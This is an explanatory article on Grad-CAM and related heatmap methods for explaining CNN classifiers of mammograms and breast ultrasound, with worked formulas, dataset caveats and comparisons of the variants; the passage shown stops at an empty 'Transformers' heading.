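# Grad-CAM and Related Heatmap Explanations in Breast Cancer Imaging

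## Breast images, classifiers and the demand for explanations

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* (Iqbal Khan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that breast cancer is the most commonly diagnosed cancer in women, with about 2.3 million new cases and 670,000 deaths in 2022. Radiologists look for it on X-ray, ultrasound and other images, and over the past decade researchers have trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a type of image classifier, to do part of this work. A CNN takes in an image and returns a score, say 0.94 for "malignant", without a reason. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is widely used to supply a reason afterwards. Without changing the trained classifier, it produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that gives each region of the image a value for its influence on the score.

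Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation because it is made after the classifier is finished. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies, of which 305 relied on post-hoc methods. Breast cancer was the most studied, with 112 studies.

### What each kind of image shows

A mammogram is an X-ray of the compressed breast. The standard examination has four images, two of each breast: a craniocaudal (CC) view from top to bottom and a mediolateral oblique (MLO) view at an angle, as Mračko, Vanovčanová and Cimrák (2023) explain in *Mammography Datasets for Neural Networks*. Fat lets most of the X-rays through and appears dark, while fibrous and glandular tissue absorbs more and appears pale. Because the image is flat, tissue from different depths overlaps, and the second view helps the radiologist tell whether an apparent lump is real.

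Digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT) reduces tissue overlap. The X-ray tube moves through an arc and takes several low-dose projections, from which a computer reconstructs a stack of thin slices. Margins hidden on a flat mammogram are often sharp on a slice. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) write in *BI-RADS v2025* that DBT picks up more distorted tissue than ordinary mammography, but a smaller share of it turns out to be cancer.

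In ultrasound, the operator moves a probe over the skin, and the machine uses echoes to draw a slice of the tissue underneath, with fluid in black and fat in mid-grey. Radiologists use it to tell cysts from solid lumps and, increasingly, as an extra screening test. The operator chooses the slice, freezes it and often leaves measuring marks on the image.

CT produces a full three-dimensional volume. In dedicated breast CT, the woman usually lies face down with one breast hanging through an opening in the table, and the scanner circles it without compression. Chest CT covers the whole thorax and is usually done for reasons other than breast imaging. The breasts lie at the edge of the image, and the resolution is high enough to show a mass but too low to show most fine calcifications. For a CNN used to detect breast lesions, the input also includes the ribs, heart and lungs.

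### From findings to a BI-RADS category

Radiologists report what they see in the terms of BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary and assessment scale of the American College of Radiology (ACR). Four findings matter most on a mammogram:

- A mass takes up space in three dimensions, and at least part of its outline bulges outward.
- Calcifications are deposits of calcium salts. They appear on roughly 85% of mammograms, and the suspicious kinds are often under half a millimetre across.
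- Architectural distortion means that something has pulled the normal tissue pattern out of shape, often into thin lines radiating from a point, with no definite mass in view.
- An asymmetry is a patch of fibroglandular tissue in one breast that does not meet the definition of a mass.

Each finding has its own descriptors. For a mass, ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists shape (oval, lobulated, round or irregular), density and margin. Margins range from circumscribed (sharply bounded) to spiculated (with lines radiating from the mass). For ultrasound, ACR's *Ultrasound Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) adds the mass's orientation, its echo pattern and whether it casts a shadow on the tissue behind it.

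A radiologist who notices a pale patch on the CC view checks the MLO view. If the patch doesn't appear there, it is an asymmetry, often just overlapping normal structures. If it appears on both views and its outline bulges, it is a mass, and the radiologist studies its margin. The radiologist also compares the patch with the same spot in the other breast and with earlier mammograms, since a new or growing patch is more worrying than one that has been there for ten years. The assessment depends on several descriptors together. In a worked example from Radiology Assistant's *BI-RADS for Mammography and Ultrasound 2013*, a dense, irregular, spiculated mass goes into category 4, which calls for a biopsy.

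| BI-RADS category | Likelihood of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Incomplete | Not given | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1 Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up, typically at six months |
| 4 Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |
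| 6 Known cancer | Already proven | Treatment |

Much of this reasoning does not correspond to a single place in the image. A heatmap on one view can highlight a spiculated margin, but it cannot show that a patch is absent from the other view or that it was smaller two years ago. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons mammograms are harder to explain than ordinary photographs.

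### Breast density

Breast density is the proportion of fibrous and glandular tissue to fatty tissue. BI-RADS grades it from A, almost entirely fatty, to D, extremely dense. Dense tissue absorbs X-rays about as well as many tumours do, so a small cancer that appears as a white spot on dark grey in a fatty breast is white on white in a dense one. The ACR describes category C as tissue that may obscure small masses, and category D as tissue that lowers the sensitivity of mammography.

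Breast density also varies widely between the datasets researchers use to train classifiers. *VinDr-Mammo* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a Vietnamese dataset in which about 90% of the breasts fall into density categories C or D. A heatmap method that does well on mostly fatty breasts could do worse on this dataset, simply because the images contain more bright tissue for the heatmap to highlight.

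### How a CNN turns pixels into a score

A computer stores a mammogram as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The first layer of a CNN holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, often three by three. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, called the filter's feature map. For example, a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives a high value wherever dark turns to bright from left to right and roughly zero over even tissue, so its feature map marks vertical edges.

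A training algorithm sets these weights. The network scores thousands of labelled images, and the algorithm repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the scores closer to the labels.

The second layer applies its filters to the feature maps of the first, the third to those of the second, and so on. Along the way the network typically sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps. Later maps are therefore coarser, but each value in them draws on a larger patch of the original image and can respond to something more complicated than an edge. ResNet-50, a common CNN, turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of only 7 × 7 values each. It then averages each map to a single number m, multiplies that number by a learned weight w for the class in question, and adds everything up with a constant b:

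total = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈m₂₀₄₈ + b

A final function converts the totals into scores between 0 and 1. A score of 0.94 does not necessarily mean that 94 out of 100 such cases are cancers, even though it looks like a probability.

The maps keep their layout until the averaging step, so the top left value of a 7 × 7 map still corresponds to the top left of the image. Grad-CAM uses this correspondence.

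Image size is a practical problem. A digital mammogram can measure 4,084 × 3,328 pixels. Shrinking it to 224 rows merges about 18 rows into one, which covers 1.3 mm of breast if each pixel is 0.07 mm wide. A calcification of half a millimetre may be lost before the image reaches the classifier, and a heatmap cannot recover it.

### Whole images, cropped lesions and detection

In whole-image classification, the CNN receives the entire mammogram and returns one score for it. The lesion may fill a hundredth of the image, and the label doesn't include its location, so a heatmap that falls on the lesion is informative. A normal mammogram has no lesion, so there is no correct place for the heatmap to fall. Because the task is hard to learn from scratch, some researchers begin with small patches. Mračko and colleagues describe a project in which Shen and colleagues trained a CNN on patches containing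 findings and then fine-tuned it on whole images. The best single model reached an AUC of 0.88 on film mammograms, meaning that it scored a random positive case higher than a random negative one 88% of the time.

Other classifiers see only a cropped image of the lesion. *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning*, for instance, treats every box that radiologists drew in VinDr-Mammo as a separate training sample. A heatmap on the lesion means much less here, because the lesion fills much of a tight crop and even a random heatmap would usually hit it. The more interesting question is whether the heatmap highlights the lesion's margin, its interior or the tissue around it.

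A detector returns boxes, each with its own score. The boxes already show where the suspected abnormalities are, so a heatmap can at most suggest why a particular box got its score. The older literature makes a similar distinction. *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis* (Lee, Gimenez and colleagues, 2017) separates computer-aided detection, which finds abnormal structures, from computer-aided diagnosis, which assesses what they signify. Usage is loose, however, and many papers with "detection" in the title describe a whole-image classifier.

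### The public datasets

Five public datasets recur often. Mračko et al., Lee et al. and Nguyen et al. describe the four mammography datasets, and *Image Translation of Breast Ultrasound to Pseudo Anatomical Display by CycleGAN* describes the ultrasound dataset, BUSI.

| Dataset | Modality | Size | Lesion outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIAS | Scanned film mammograms, MLO view only | 322 images | Circles |
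| CBIS-DDSM | Scanned film mammograms | 753 calcification and 891 mass cases | Pixel masks |
| INbreast | Digital mammograms | 410 images | Contours |
| VinDr-Mammo | Digital mammograms | 20,000 images | Boxes, for findings above BI-RADS 2 only |
| BUSI | Ultrasound | 780 images | Hand-traced masks |

The outlines are less accurate than the table suggests. An algorithm drew the mass outlines in CBIS-DDSM. When Lee and colleagues compared 118 of them with a radiologist's hand-drawn contours, the average Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so that 1 is a perfect match) was 0.79. For the outlines in the original DDSM collection, it was only 0.40. Mračko and colleagues also report that some of the calcification masks are far too large. Errors in the outlines and masks can therefore raise or lower a heatmap's score.

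INbreast and VinDr-Mammo come without biopsy results, so *Improving Normal/Abnormal and Benign/Malignant Classifications in Mammography with ROI-Stratified Deep Learning* counts BI-RADS 2 and 3 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant. Its classifier therefore learns to predict a radiologist's suspicion rather than proven cancer.

BUSI has the worst problems. *Curated benchmark dataset for ultrasound based breast lesion analysis* reports significant defects in more than 40% of BUSI images, including duplicates, pictures of the armpit and measuring marks left on the image. *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification* kept only 457 of the 647 BUSI images with lesions. Duplicates can put the same picture in both the training and test sets, which makes the classifier look better than it is. Operators place measuring marks at the edge of the lesion, so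 a heatmap that highlights that edge could reflect either the lesion or the marks.

### Why people ask for explanations

A CNN can learn to rely on an irrelevant image feature that correlates with the label, a failure called shortcut learning. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. Classifiers for collapsed lungs have learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. Mammography models trained on images from one manufacturer learned features specific to its machines and did worse on other equipment. Test results do not reveal a shortcut if the test images also contain it. A heatmap that highlights the drain might reveal the problem, which is probably the best argument for developers to use heatmaps.

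Clinicians have a more immediate use for explanations, which is checking individual predictions. Aktas and colleagues compare a bare score to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". A radiologist who disagrees with such a score has nothing to examine. If a heatmap shows that the score came from a skin fold or a surgical clip, the radiologist can disregard the score. If the heatmap highlights a faint distortion that the radiologist missed, the radiologist has reason to look again. Heatmaps may also help clinicians find out what went wrong after a mistake.

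The law creates some demand for explanations, though less than people often assume. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but these duties start only in August 2028 for AI inside medical devices. The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover medical devices.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

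All of these uses assume that the heatmap accurately shows which parts of the image the classifier's score depends on. Suppose a hospital examines women with suspicious lumps on one scanner and everybody else on another, and the first scanner leaves a small marker in the corner of each image. A CNN trained on these images can do very well by detecting the marker. Suppose it gives a score of 0.94 to an image with a tumour and a marker. Painting over the tumour with ordinary tissue lowers the score only to 0.93, while painting over the marker instead lowers it to 0.20, so the score depends on the marker.

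A heatmap that lit up the marker would be faithful, since it would show what the classifier used, but not plausible, because no radiologist would point there. Anyone who saw it would know something was wrong. A heatmap that lit up the tumour would be plausible but unfaithful. A method that responds mostly to bright, sharp-edged structures could easily produce one, whatever the classifier has learned. Aktas and colleagues are right to consider this the more worrying case, because on the screen it looks exactly like a good explanation.

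Most checks in the literature concern plausibility. Of the 193 studies in Fotopoulos's review that validated their explanations, 104 relied on experts or users and only 10 on quantitative metrics alone. Comparing heatmaps with lesion outlines is stricter than asking whether they look sensible, because a highlighted area over dense tissue next to a tumour can look sensible to a reader and still miss the outline. But the unfaithful heatmap in the example above would pass the stricter test too. Finding out what the classifier had used required changing the image and checking the score again.

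## How Grad-CAM and its variants compute a heatmap

### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM suits networks that, like ResNet-50, end by averaging each of the last feature maps and taking a weighted sum of the averages.

The averaging can just as well come last. CAM multiplies every value in a feature map by the map's weight and adds the weighted maps position by position, which gives a grid instead of a single number:

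M(i, j) = w₁A₁(i, j) + w₂A₂(i, j) + … = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)

M is the heatmap, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, wₖ is the weight that links map k to the chosen class, and Σₖ is the sum over all maps. The average of M over all positions, plus the constant b, equals the network's score for the class. M therefore splits the score among positions, except for b, which is not tied to any position.

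The method only works if the network goes straight from the averaging step to a single final layer of weights. AlexNet and VGG, two older CNNs, instead feed the feature maps into several fully connected layers. Every position of every map has its own weights there, and later layers mix the results, so no single weight wₖ exists for a map. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with averaging and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. The bigger drawback for a hospital is that a retrained network is a different classifier, so its heatmaps do not explain the original network's scores.

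### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed this restriction by replacing the learned weight with a gradient. The gradient of a class total with respect to one value in a feature map is the rate at which the total changes when that value rises very slightly and the layer's other values stay the same. Any CNN has such gradients, whatever layers follow the feature maps.

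1. Choose a class, such as "malignant", and a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Run the image through the network and store the layer's feature maps and the total for the class.
3. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to every value in every stored map. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, does this in one backward pass. The network's weights stay as they are.
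4. Average the gradients within each map to get one weight per map.
5. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, rescale it, colour it and lay it over the image.

Step 4 uses the first of Grad-CAM's two formulas and step 5 the second:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j) )

Here y is the total for the chosen class, before the final function turns it into a score between 0 and 1. ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the gradient of y with respect to the value at row i and column j of map k. Z is the number of positions in a map (49 for a 7 × 7 map), αₖ is the weight of map k, and L is the heatmap. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

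Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what supports the class. They reasoned that negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without the ReLU, the error rate for locating objects in everyday photographs rose from about 60% to 75%.

In a network like ResNet-50, each value in a last-layer map affects the total only through the map's average, so its gradient is wₖ/Z at every position. The average of these gradients, αₖ, is therefore also wₖ/Z. Rescaling the heatmap removes the effect of the shared factor 1/Z, so Grad-CAM at the last layer of such a network is CAM with a ReLU.

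### A worked example

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each 2 × 2, and the class is "malignant". The first map responds to lines radiating from a mass and the second to smooth, sharply bounded edges:

A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], with weight α₁ = 0.5

A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weight α₂ = −1

The weighted sum is

0.5 × [[4, 0], [0, 0]] − 1 × [[0, 0], [0, 2]] = [[2, 0], [0, −2]]

and ReLU leaves [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. On the screen, the top left corner is red and the rest is blue.

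The ReLU removes the evidence against cancer from the heatmap. In a network like ResNet-50, the four values before the ReLU add up to the class total without its constant b. Here they add up to zero, because the smooth edge at the bottom right lowered the total by exactly as much as the radiating lines raised it. A radiologist who saw only the heatmap would conclude that the network had detected only suspicious features.

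Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that recovers the negative values ReLU removed. It reverses the sign of every gradient, so the weights become −0.5 and 1, the sum becomes [[−2, 0], [0, 2]], and ReLU leaves [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. They call this a counterfactual explanation because it marks the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. Placing the two heatmaps side by side would show a reader both the positive and negative parts of the original sum.

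### What the colours mean

Before colouring a heatmap, software usually rescales it so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Scaled to a maximum of 1, the example heatmap [[2, 0], [0, 0]] becomes [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. So does [[0.02, 0], [0, 0]], which has a hundredth of the evidence. Red therefore marks the highest value in an image but doesn't show how high that value is. An image with almost nothing in it can produce as vivid a heatmap as one with a spiculated cancer.

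Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. In [[2.0, 1.9], [1.9, 1.9]] the evidence is spread almost evenly, but rescaling again gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]], a single hot spot. Almost any image, including a normal mammogram, will therefore have a red area somewhere. Using the same colour scale for all images would keep weak heatmaps pale, and printing the maximum next to each image would at least let the reader see which heatmaps are weak.

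The same problem arises when researchers turn a heatmap into a box or outline. They usually set the cut-off as a share of the heatmap's own maximum (Zhou and colleagues used 20%, Selvaraju and colleagues 15%), so a weak heatmap produces a box as easily as a strong one.

### Resolution and the choice of layer

A heatmap cannot be finer than the feature maps it is computed from. If a network shrinks a 512 × 512 pixel image 32-fold along each side, its last feature maps have 16 × 16 cells. If the image covers a field 20 cm wide, each cell spans 12.5 mm, which is 25 times the width of a half-millimetre calcification. With an input of 224 × 224 pixels, the grid is 7 × 7 and each cell spans almost 3 cm, which is wider than many cancers.

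Software enlarges the coarse grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends each cell into its neighbours and turns a few square blocks into a smooth glow. The glow can look as though it follows the contour of a mass, but interpolation adds no detail. Each cell also draws on a patch of the image larger than the cell, so even the glow's position is approximate. A reader can use a red area over a cluster of calcifications to see which part of the breast mattered, but not which calcifications did or whether their shape played any role. Selvaraju and colleagues had the same problem with photographs of bicycles, whose frames were too thin for a 14 × 14 grid.

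An earlier layer has a finer grid. If the network has shrunk the 512-pixel image only eightfold, each map has 64 × 64 cells, each about 3 mm wide. But earlier maps respond to simpler patterns, such as edges and textures, which occur all over the breast. More layers also separate these maps from the output, so a single average gradient describes a map's effect less well. When Selvaraju and colleagues used earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the heatmaps located objects progressively worse.

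Zhou and colleagues instead got a finer grid by removing some of the last convolutional layers before retraining. GoogLeNet, another CNN, went from a 7 × 7 grid to 14 × 14. Its error in locating objects fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, while its classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

The best layer can also depend on the heatmap method. Ghorbel, Siyavashi and Herglotz (2026), in *Explainability in ConvNeXt V2 for Contrast-Enhanced Spectral Mammography*, computed heatmaps at two late layers of a modern CNN. On correctly classified cancers, Grad-CAM did far better in a pixel-removal test at the earlier layer, while Score-CAM, a variant described below, did far better at the final one. Comparing the two methods at a single layer could therefore favor either one, depending on the layer chosen.

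### What a heatmap for "benign" can mean

If a classifier has separate outputs for "malignant" and "benign", Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for either. The malignant heatmap is easier to interpret because cancers usually have a location. The benign heatmap may also highlight a specific feature of a benign lesion. For example, a smooth, sharply bounded margin is evidence that a mass is harmless, and a network may well have a feature map that responds to it.

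A normal breast contains no such evidence. The network may classify it as benign because none of the maps that respond to suspicious patterns had high values, so the constant b decided the result. Neither the lack of high values nor the constant has a location that a heatmap could mark. Ghorbel and colleagues make this argument about their own benign cases. In their example, Grad-CAM gave only weak responses around the edge of the breast and over broad areas of texture. After rescaling, weak responses like these can appear as red as strong ones, and a reader may wonder why the skin line would indicate a benign result.

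The heatmap also depends on which output it is computed from. The final function converts a malignant total and a benign total into two scores, which depend only on the difference between the totals. If dense tissue raises both totals by 3, the scores do not change, but a heatmap computed from either total highlights the dense tissue.

Lerma and Lucas (2022) point out in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that some software uses the final score instead of the total. With two classes, the final scores add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The dense tissue then no longer appears in the benign heatmap, which becomes identical to the counterfactual heatmap for "malignant". "Grad-CAM for the benign class" can therefore refer to different heatmaps in different papers.

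### Variants that change how the gradients are used

Grad-CAM's averaging step can put colour in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has the values [[4, 0], [0, 4]] and the gradients are [[3, 0], [0, −1]]. The top left response raises the class total, and the bottom right response lowers it. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and colours both corners equally. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) introduces HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by its own gradient instead of the average. This gives [[12, 0], [0, −4]], and after the ReLU only the top left corner remains.

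Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks only locations that raised the class total if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50 and other networks that average their last feature maps, all the gradients within a map are equal, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap at that layer. Grad-CAM's fault appears at earlier layers and in networks that weight positions differently.

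Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed Grad-CAM++ to address two other problems they observed in Grad-CAM, which often marks only one of several objects of the same class, or only part of an object. In a breast image, this could mean one of two masses, or one end of a long lesion. They attribute both problems to the small weight Grad-CAM gives a feature map with a small active area. In their example, three 80-position maps respond at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 wherever a map responds. Grad-CAM therefore gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller responses fade from the heatmap.

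Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

αₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ cₖ(i, j) · ReLU( gₖ(i, j) ), where cₖ(i, j) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(i, j) · Sₖ)

In this simplified form of the formula, gₖ(i, j) is the gradient at one position, Sₖ is the sum of the values in map k, and cₖ(i, j) is zero wherever the gradient is zero. The weights for the three maps in the illustration are 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer to equal.

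In real networks the correction has little effect. Lerma and Lucas ran 10,000 photographs through VGG-16 and found that gₖ(i, j) · Sₖ is usually tiny compared with 2, so nearly every cₖ(i, j) is about one half. Rescaling removes this constant factor, which leaves Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. Occasionally the denominator is close to zero and the coefficient becomes extremely large in magnitude; the most extreme value was about −1.4 million. Lerma and Lucas also found programs that drop negative gradients and still call the result Grad-CAM.

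Dropping negative gradients removes more of the evidence against the class than the final ReLU does. Suppose two feature maps respond at the same position, one adding 2 to the heatmap and the other subtracting 2. Grad-CAM shows 0 there because the two contributions cancel, but a method that drops negative gradients shows 2.

EGrad-CAM is a variant that researchers have used on breast ultrasound. It leaves out feature maps that carry little information, which its designers measure by entropy. AlZoubi, Eskandari and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *Explainable DCNN Decision Framework for Breast Lesion Classification from Ultrasound Images*:

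H = −Σₙ pₙ log₂ pₙ

Here pₙ is the share of positions in the map that have the value n, on a scale from 0 to 255. A map with the same value everywhere has an entropy of 0. EGrad-CAM keeps only maps whose entropy exceeds 0 or some higher threshold, and then proceeds like Grad-CAM.

Entropy measures how varied a map is, but a varied map is not necessarily relevant. A 14 × 14 map that is zero in all but one cell has an entropy of only 0.05. A single calcification could produce such a map, and a threshold of 0.1 would discard it.

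*Analyzing explainability of YOLO-based breast cancer detection using heat map visualizations* (Ariyametkul and Paing, 2025) tests two more variants on mammograms, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM. When XGrad-CAM averages the gradients for a feature map, it gives more weight to positions where the map's values are high. LayerCAM weights each position by its own positive gradient, which makes heatmaps from earlier layers more usable. It can also merge heatmaps from several layers for sharper detail.

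### Variants without gradients

Gradients measure the effect of very small changes, so they can misjudge how much a feature map matters. When a score is near its maximum, a small change in a feature map barely affects it, even if that map is what raised the score. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the opposite error. Of three feature maps, the one with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least when the network received only the region that map covered.

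Score-CAM directly measures how each feature map affects the network's score. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so the image stays visible where the map is high and goes dark elsewhere. The network scores this masked image, and Score-CAM subtracts the score of a baseline such as an all-black image. After repeating this for every feature map, it converts the differences into weights and adds up the weighted maps as Grad-CAM does.

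In the published algorithm, the conversion produces weights that are always positive and add up to 1, so no feature map can count against the class. If the two maps in the worked example change the output by 0.5 and −1, their weights become 0.82 and 0.18, and the heatmap is roughly [[3.3, 0], [0, 0.4]]. The smooth edge, which was evidence against cancer, now appears as faint evidence for it. The masked images are also a concern because a mammogram that is black except for one bright patch resembles nothing in the training data, and the network's score for it may be arbitrary.

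Ablation-CAM, from Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leaves the image alone and removes feature maps instead. It sets one map to zero, reruns the rest of the network and records how far the class total falls:

αₖ = (y − y₋ₖ) / y

y₋ₖ is the total without map k. If the total is 5 and drops to 4 when the map is gone, the map's weight is 0.2. The formula has a trap, though. If the total is −2 and drops to −3, the map supported the class, but its weight comes out as −0.5. For a class with a negative total, the signs are reversed unless the software corrects for it. Removing one map at a time also underrates duplicates. If two maps respond to the same spiculated margin, the network can manage without either one, and both may get low weights.

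Both methods are slow. *CF-CAM* (2025) notes that Ablation-CAM needs one run of the network per feature map plus one for the original image. That makes 2,049 runs for the last layer of ResNet-50. Several newer methods reduce the number of runs by grouping similar maps, including *Cluster-CAM* (2023) and Ablation-CAM++, which *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes.

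Eigen-CAM is fast but does not take the class into account. *Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) arranges the feature maps as a table with one row per position and one column per map. The heatmap is the value at each position of the table's first principal component, the combination of maps that captures the most variation across positions. For the two maps in the worked example, Eigen-CAM gives [[4, 0], [0, 0]], the stronger of the two, without using the weights 0.5 and −1. If the bottom right value were 5 instead of 2, it would give [[0, 0], [0, 5]] and mark the edge that counted against cancer.

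Eigen-CAM does not use the chosen class, so its heatmap for "malignant" is the same as its heatmap for "benign". *CAManim* (2023) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog in which Eigen-CAM marked the dog although the chosen class was the cat. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count this independence from the class as a strength. When they altered images slightly so that the network misclassified them, the Eigen-CAM heatmaps hardly changed and still fell on the object. This is useful for finding objects, but a heatmap that stays the same when the prediction changes cannot explain the prediction. EigenGrad-CAM makes the heatmap depend on the class by multiplying the feature maps by their gradients before computing the principal component.

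Ghorbel and colleagues combine the two approaches in Hybrid-CAM. It starts from a Grad-CAM heatmap, blurs all but the 1% of the image with the highest heatmap values, and measures how much of the class total remains. It repeats this with larger unblurred shares, up to 90%, and strengthens the areas that keep the total high.

### Other routes to a heatmap

Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. A program covers one small patch of the image, records how far the class score falls, then moves the patch and repeats until it has covered the whole image. The drops in score form the heatmap. If the score rises instead, the covered region had counted against the class.

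Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth results. They also used occlusion as a standard for judging Grad-CAM. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, which is low but higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for the three older methods they tested, including CAM. In breast images, the patch's fill also matters, because a grey square on a fatty breast may resemble a mass, and a black one on an ultrasound image may resemble a cyst.

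Other methods compute gradients for the image pixels instead of the feature maps. This gives full resolution, but the results tend to look like noise, and heatmaps for different classes can be nearly identical. Guided Backpropagation reduces the noise by passing back only positive gradients. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM heatmap, so fine detail remains only in the region that Grad-CAM highlighted.

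Integrated Gradients deals with scores that have reached their ceiling. It starts from a baseline image, often entirely black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the real image. At each step it computes the gradient for every pixel:

value of pixel p = (xₚ − x′ₚ) × (average gradient for p over all the steps)

Here xₚ is the pixel's brightness in the real image and x′ₚ its brightness in the baseline. Suppose a score rises one for one with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient method would assign the pixel no importance. Between a baseline of 0 and the real brightness of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns the pixel 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

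The heatmap's pixel values always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. If the baseline is black, xₚ − x′ₚ is zero for every black pixel, so the heatmap cannot highlight black regions. On ultrasound, these include the inside of a cyst and the darkest shadows behind a mass, both of which radiologists use.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into segments of similarly bright pixels. It hides random sets of segments, collects the network's score for each altered image and fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from the set of visible segments. The fit gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. Each segment's coefficient in the linear model determines its colour in the heatmap. A different random draw gives a somewhat different model, and if the segments cut across a lesion, the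 heatmap's regions will also cut across it.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also hides segments, but it divides the score among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. A segment's value is the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every order in which the segments could appear. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.5 with only the margin of a mass visible, 0.2 with only its interior visible and 0.9 with both. The margin adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. The interior adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

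This rule handles duplicates more fairly than removing one item at a time. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) applies it to feature maps and treats Ablation-CAM's weights as a rough approximation to Shapley values. Exact Shapley values are impractical to calculate for more than a few segments, because 100 segments have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of these combinations.

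Balve and Hendrix (2024), in *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, timed three of these methods on crops from the MIAS mammograms. Grad-CAM took 0.29 seconds per image, Kernel SHAP 4.48 and LIME 50.5. LIME's heatmaps varied substantially between runs on the same image, and Kernel SHAP's varied less. Grad-CAM gives the same result every time because it involves no random sampling.

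| Method | Source of the heatmap's values | Depends on the class? | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Learned weights of the final layer | Yes | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of each feature map | Yes | 1, plus a backward pass |
| HiResCAM | Gradient times value at each position | Yes | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | Yes | 1, plus a backward pass |
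| EGrad-CAM | Grad-CAM without low-entropy maps | Yes | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image masked by each map | Yes | About 1 per feature map |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the total without each map | Yes | 1 per feature map, plus 1 |
| Eigen-CAM | First principal component of the maps | No | 1 |
| Occlusion | Fall in the score behind a moving patch | Yes | 1 per patch position |
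| Integrated Gradients | Pixel gradients on the way from a baseline | Yes | Tens to hundreds, each with a backward pass |
| LIME | Linear model of scores with segments hidden | Yes | Hundreds or more |
| Kernel SHAP | Estimated Shapley value of each segment | Yes | Hundreds or more |

### Transformers

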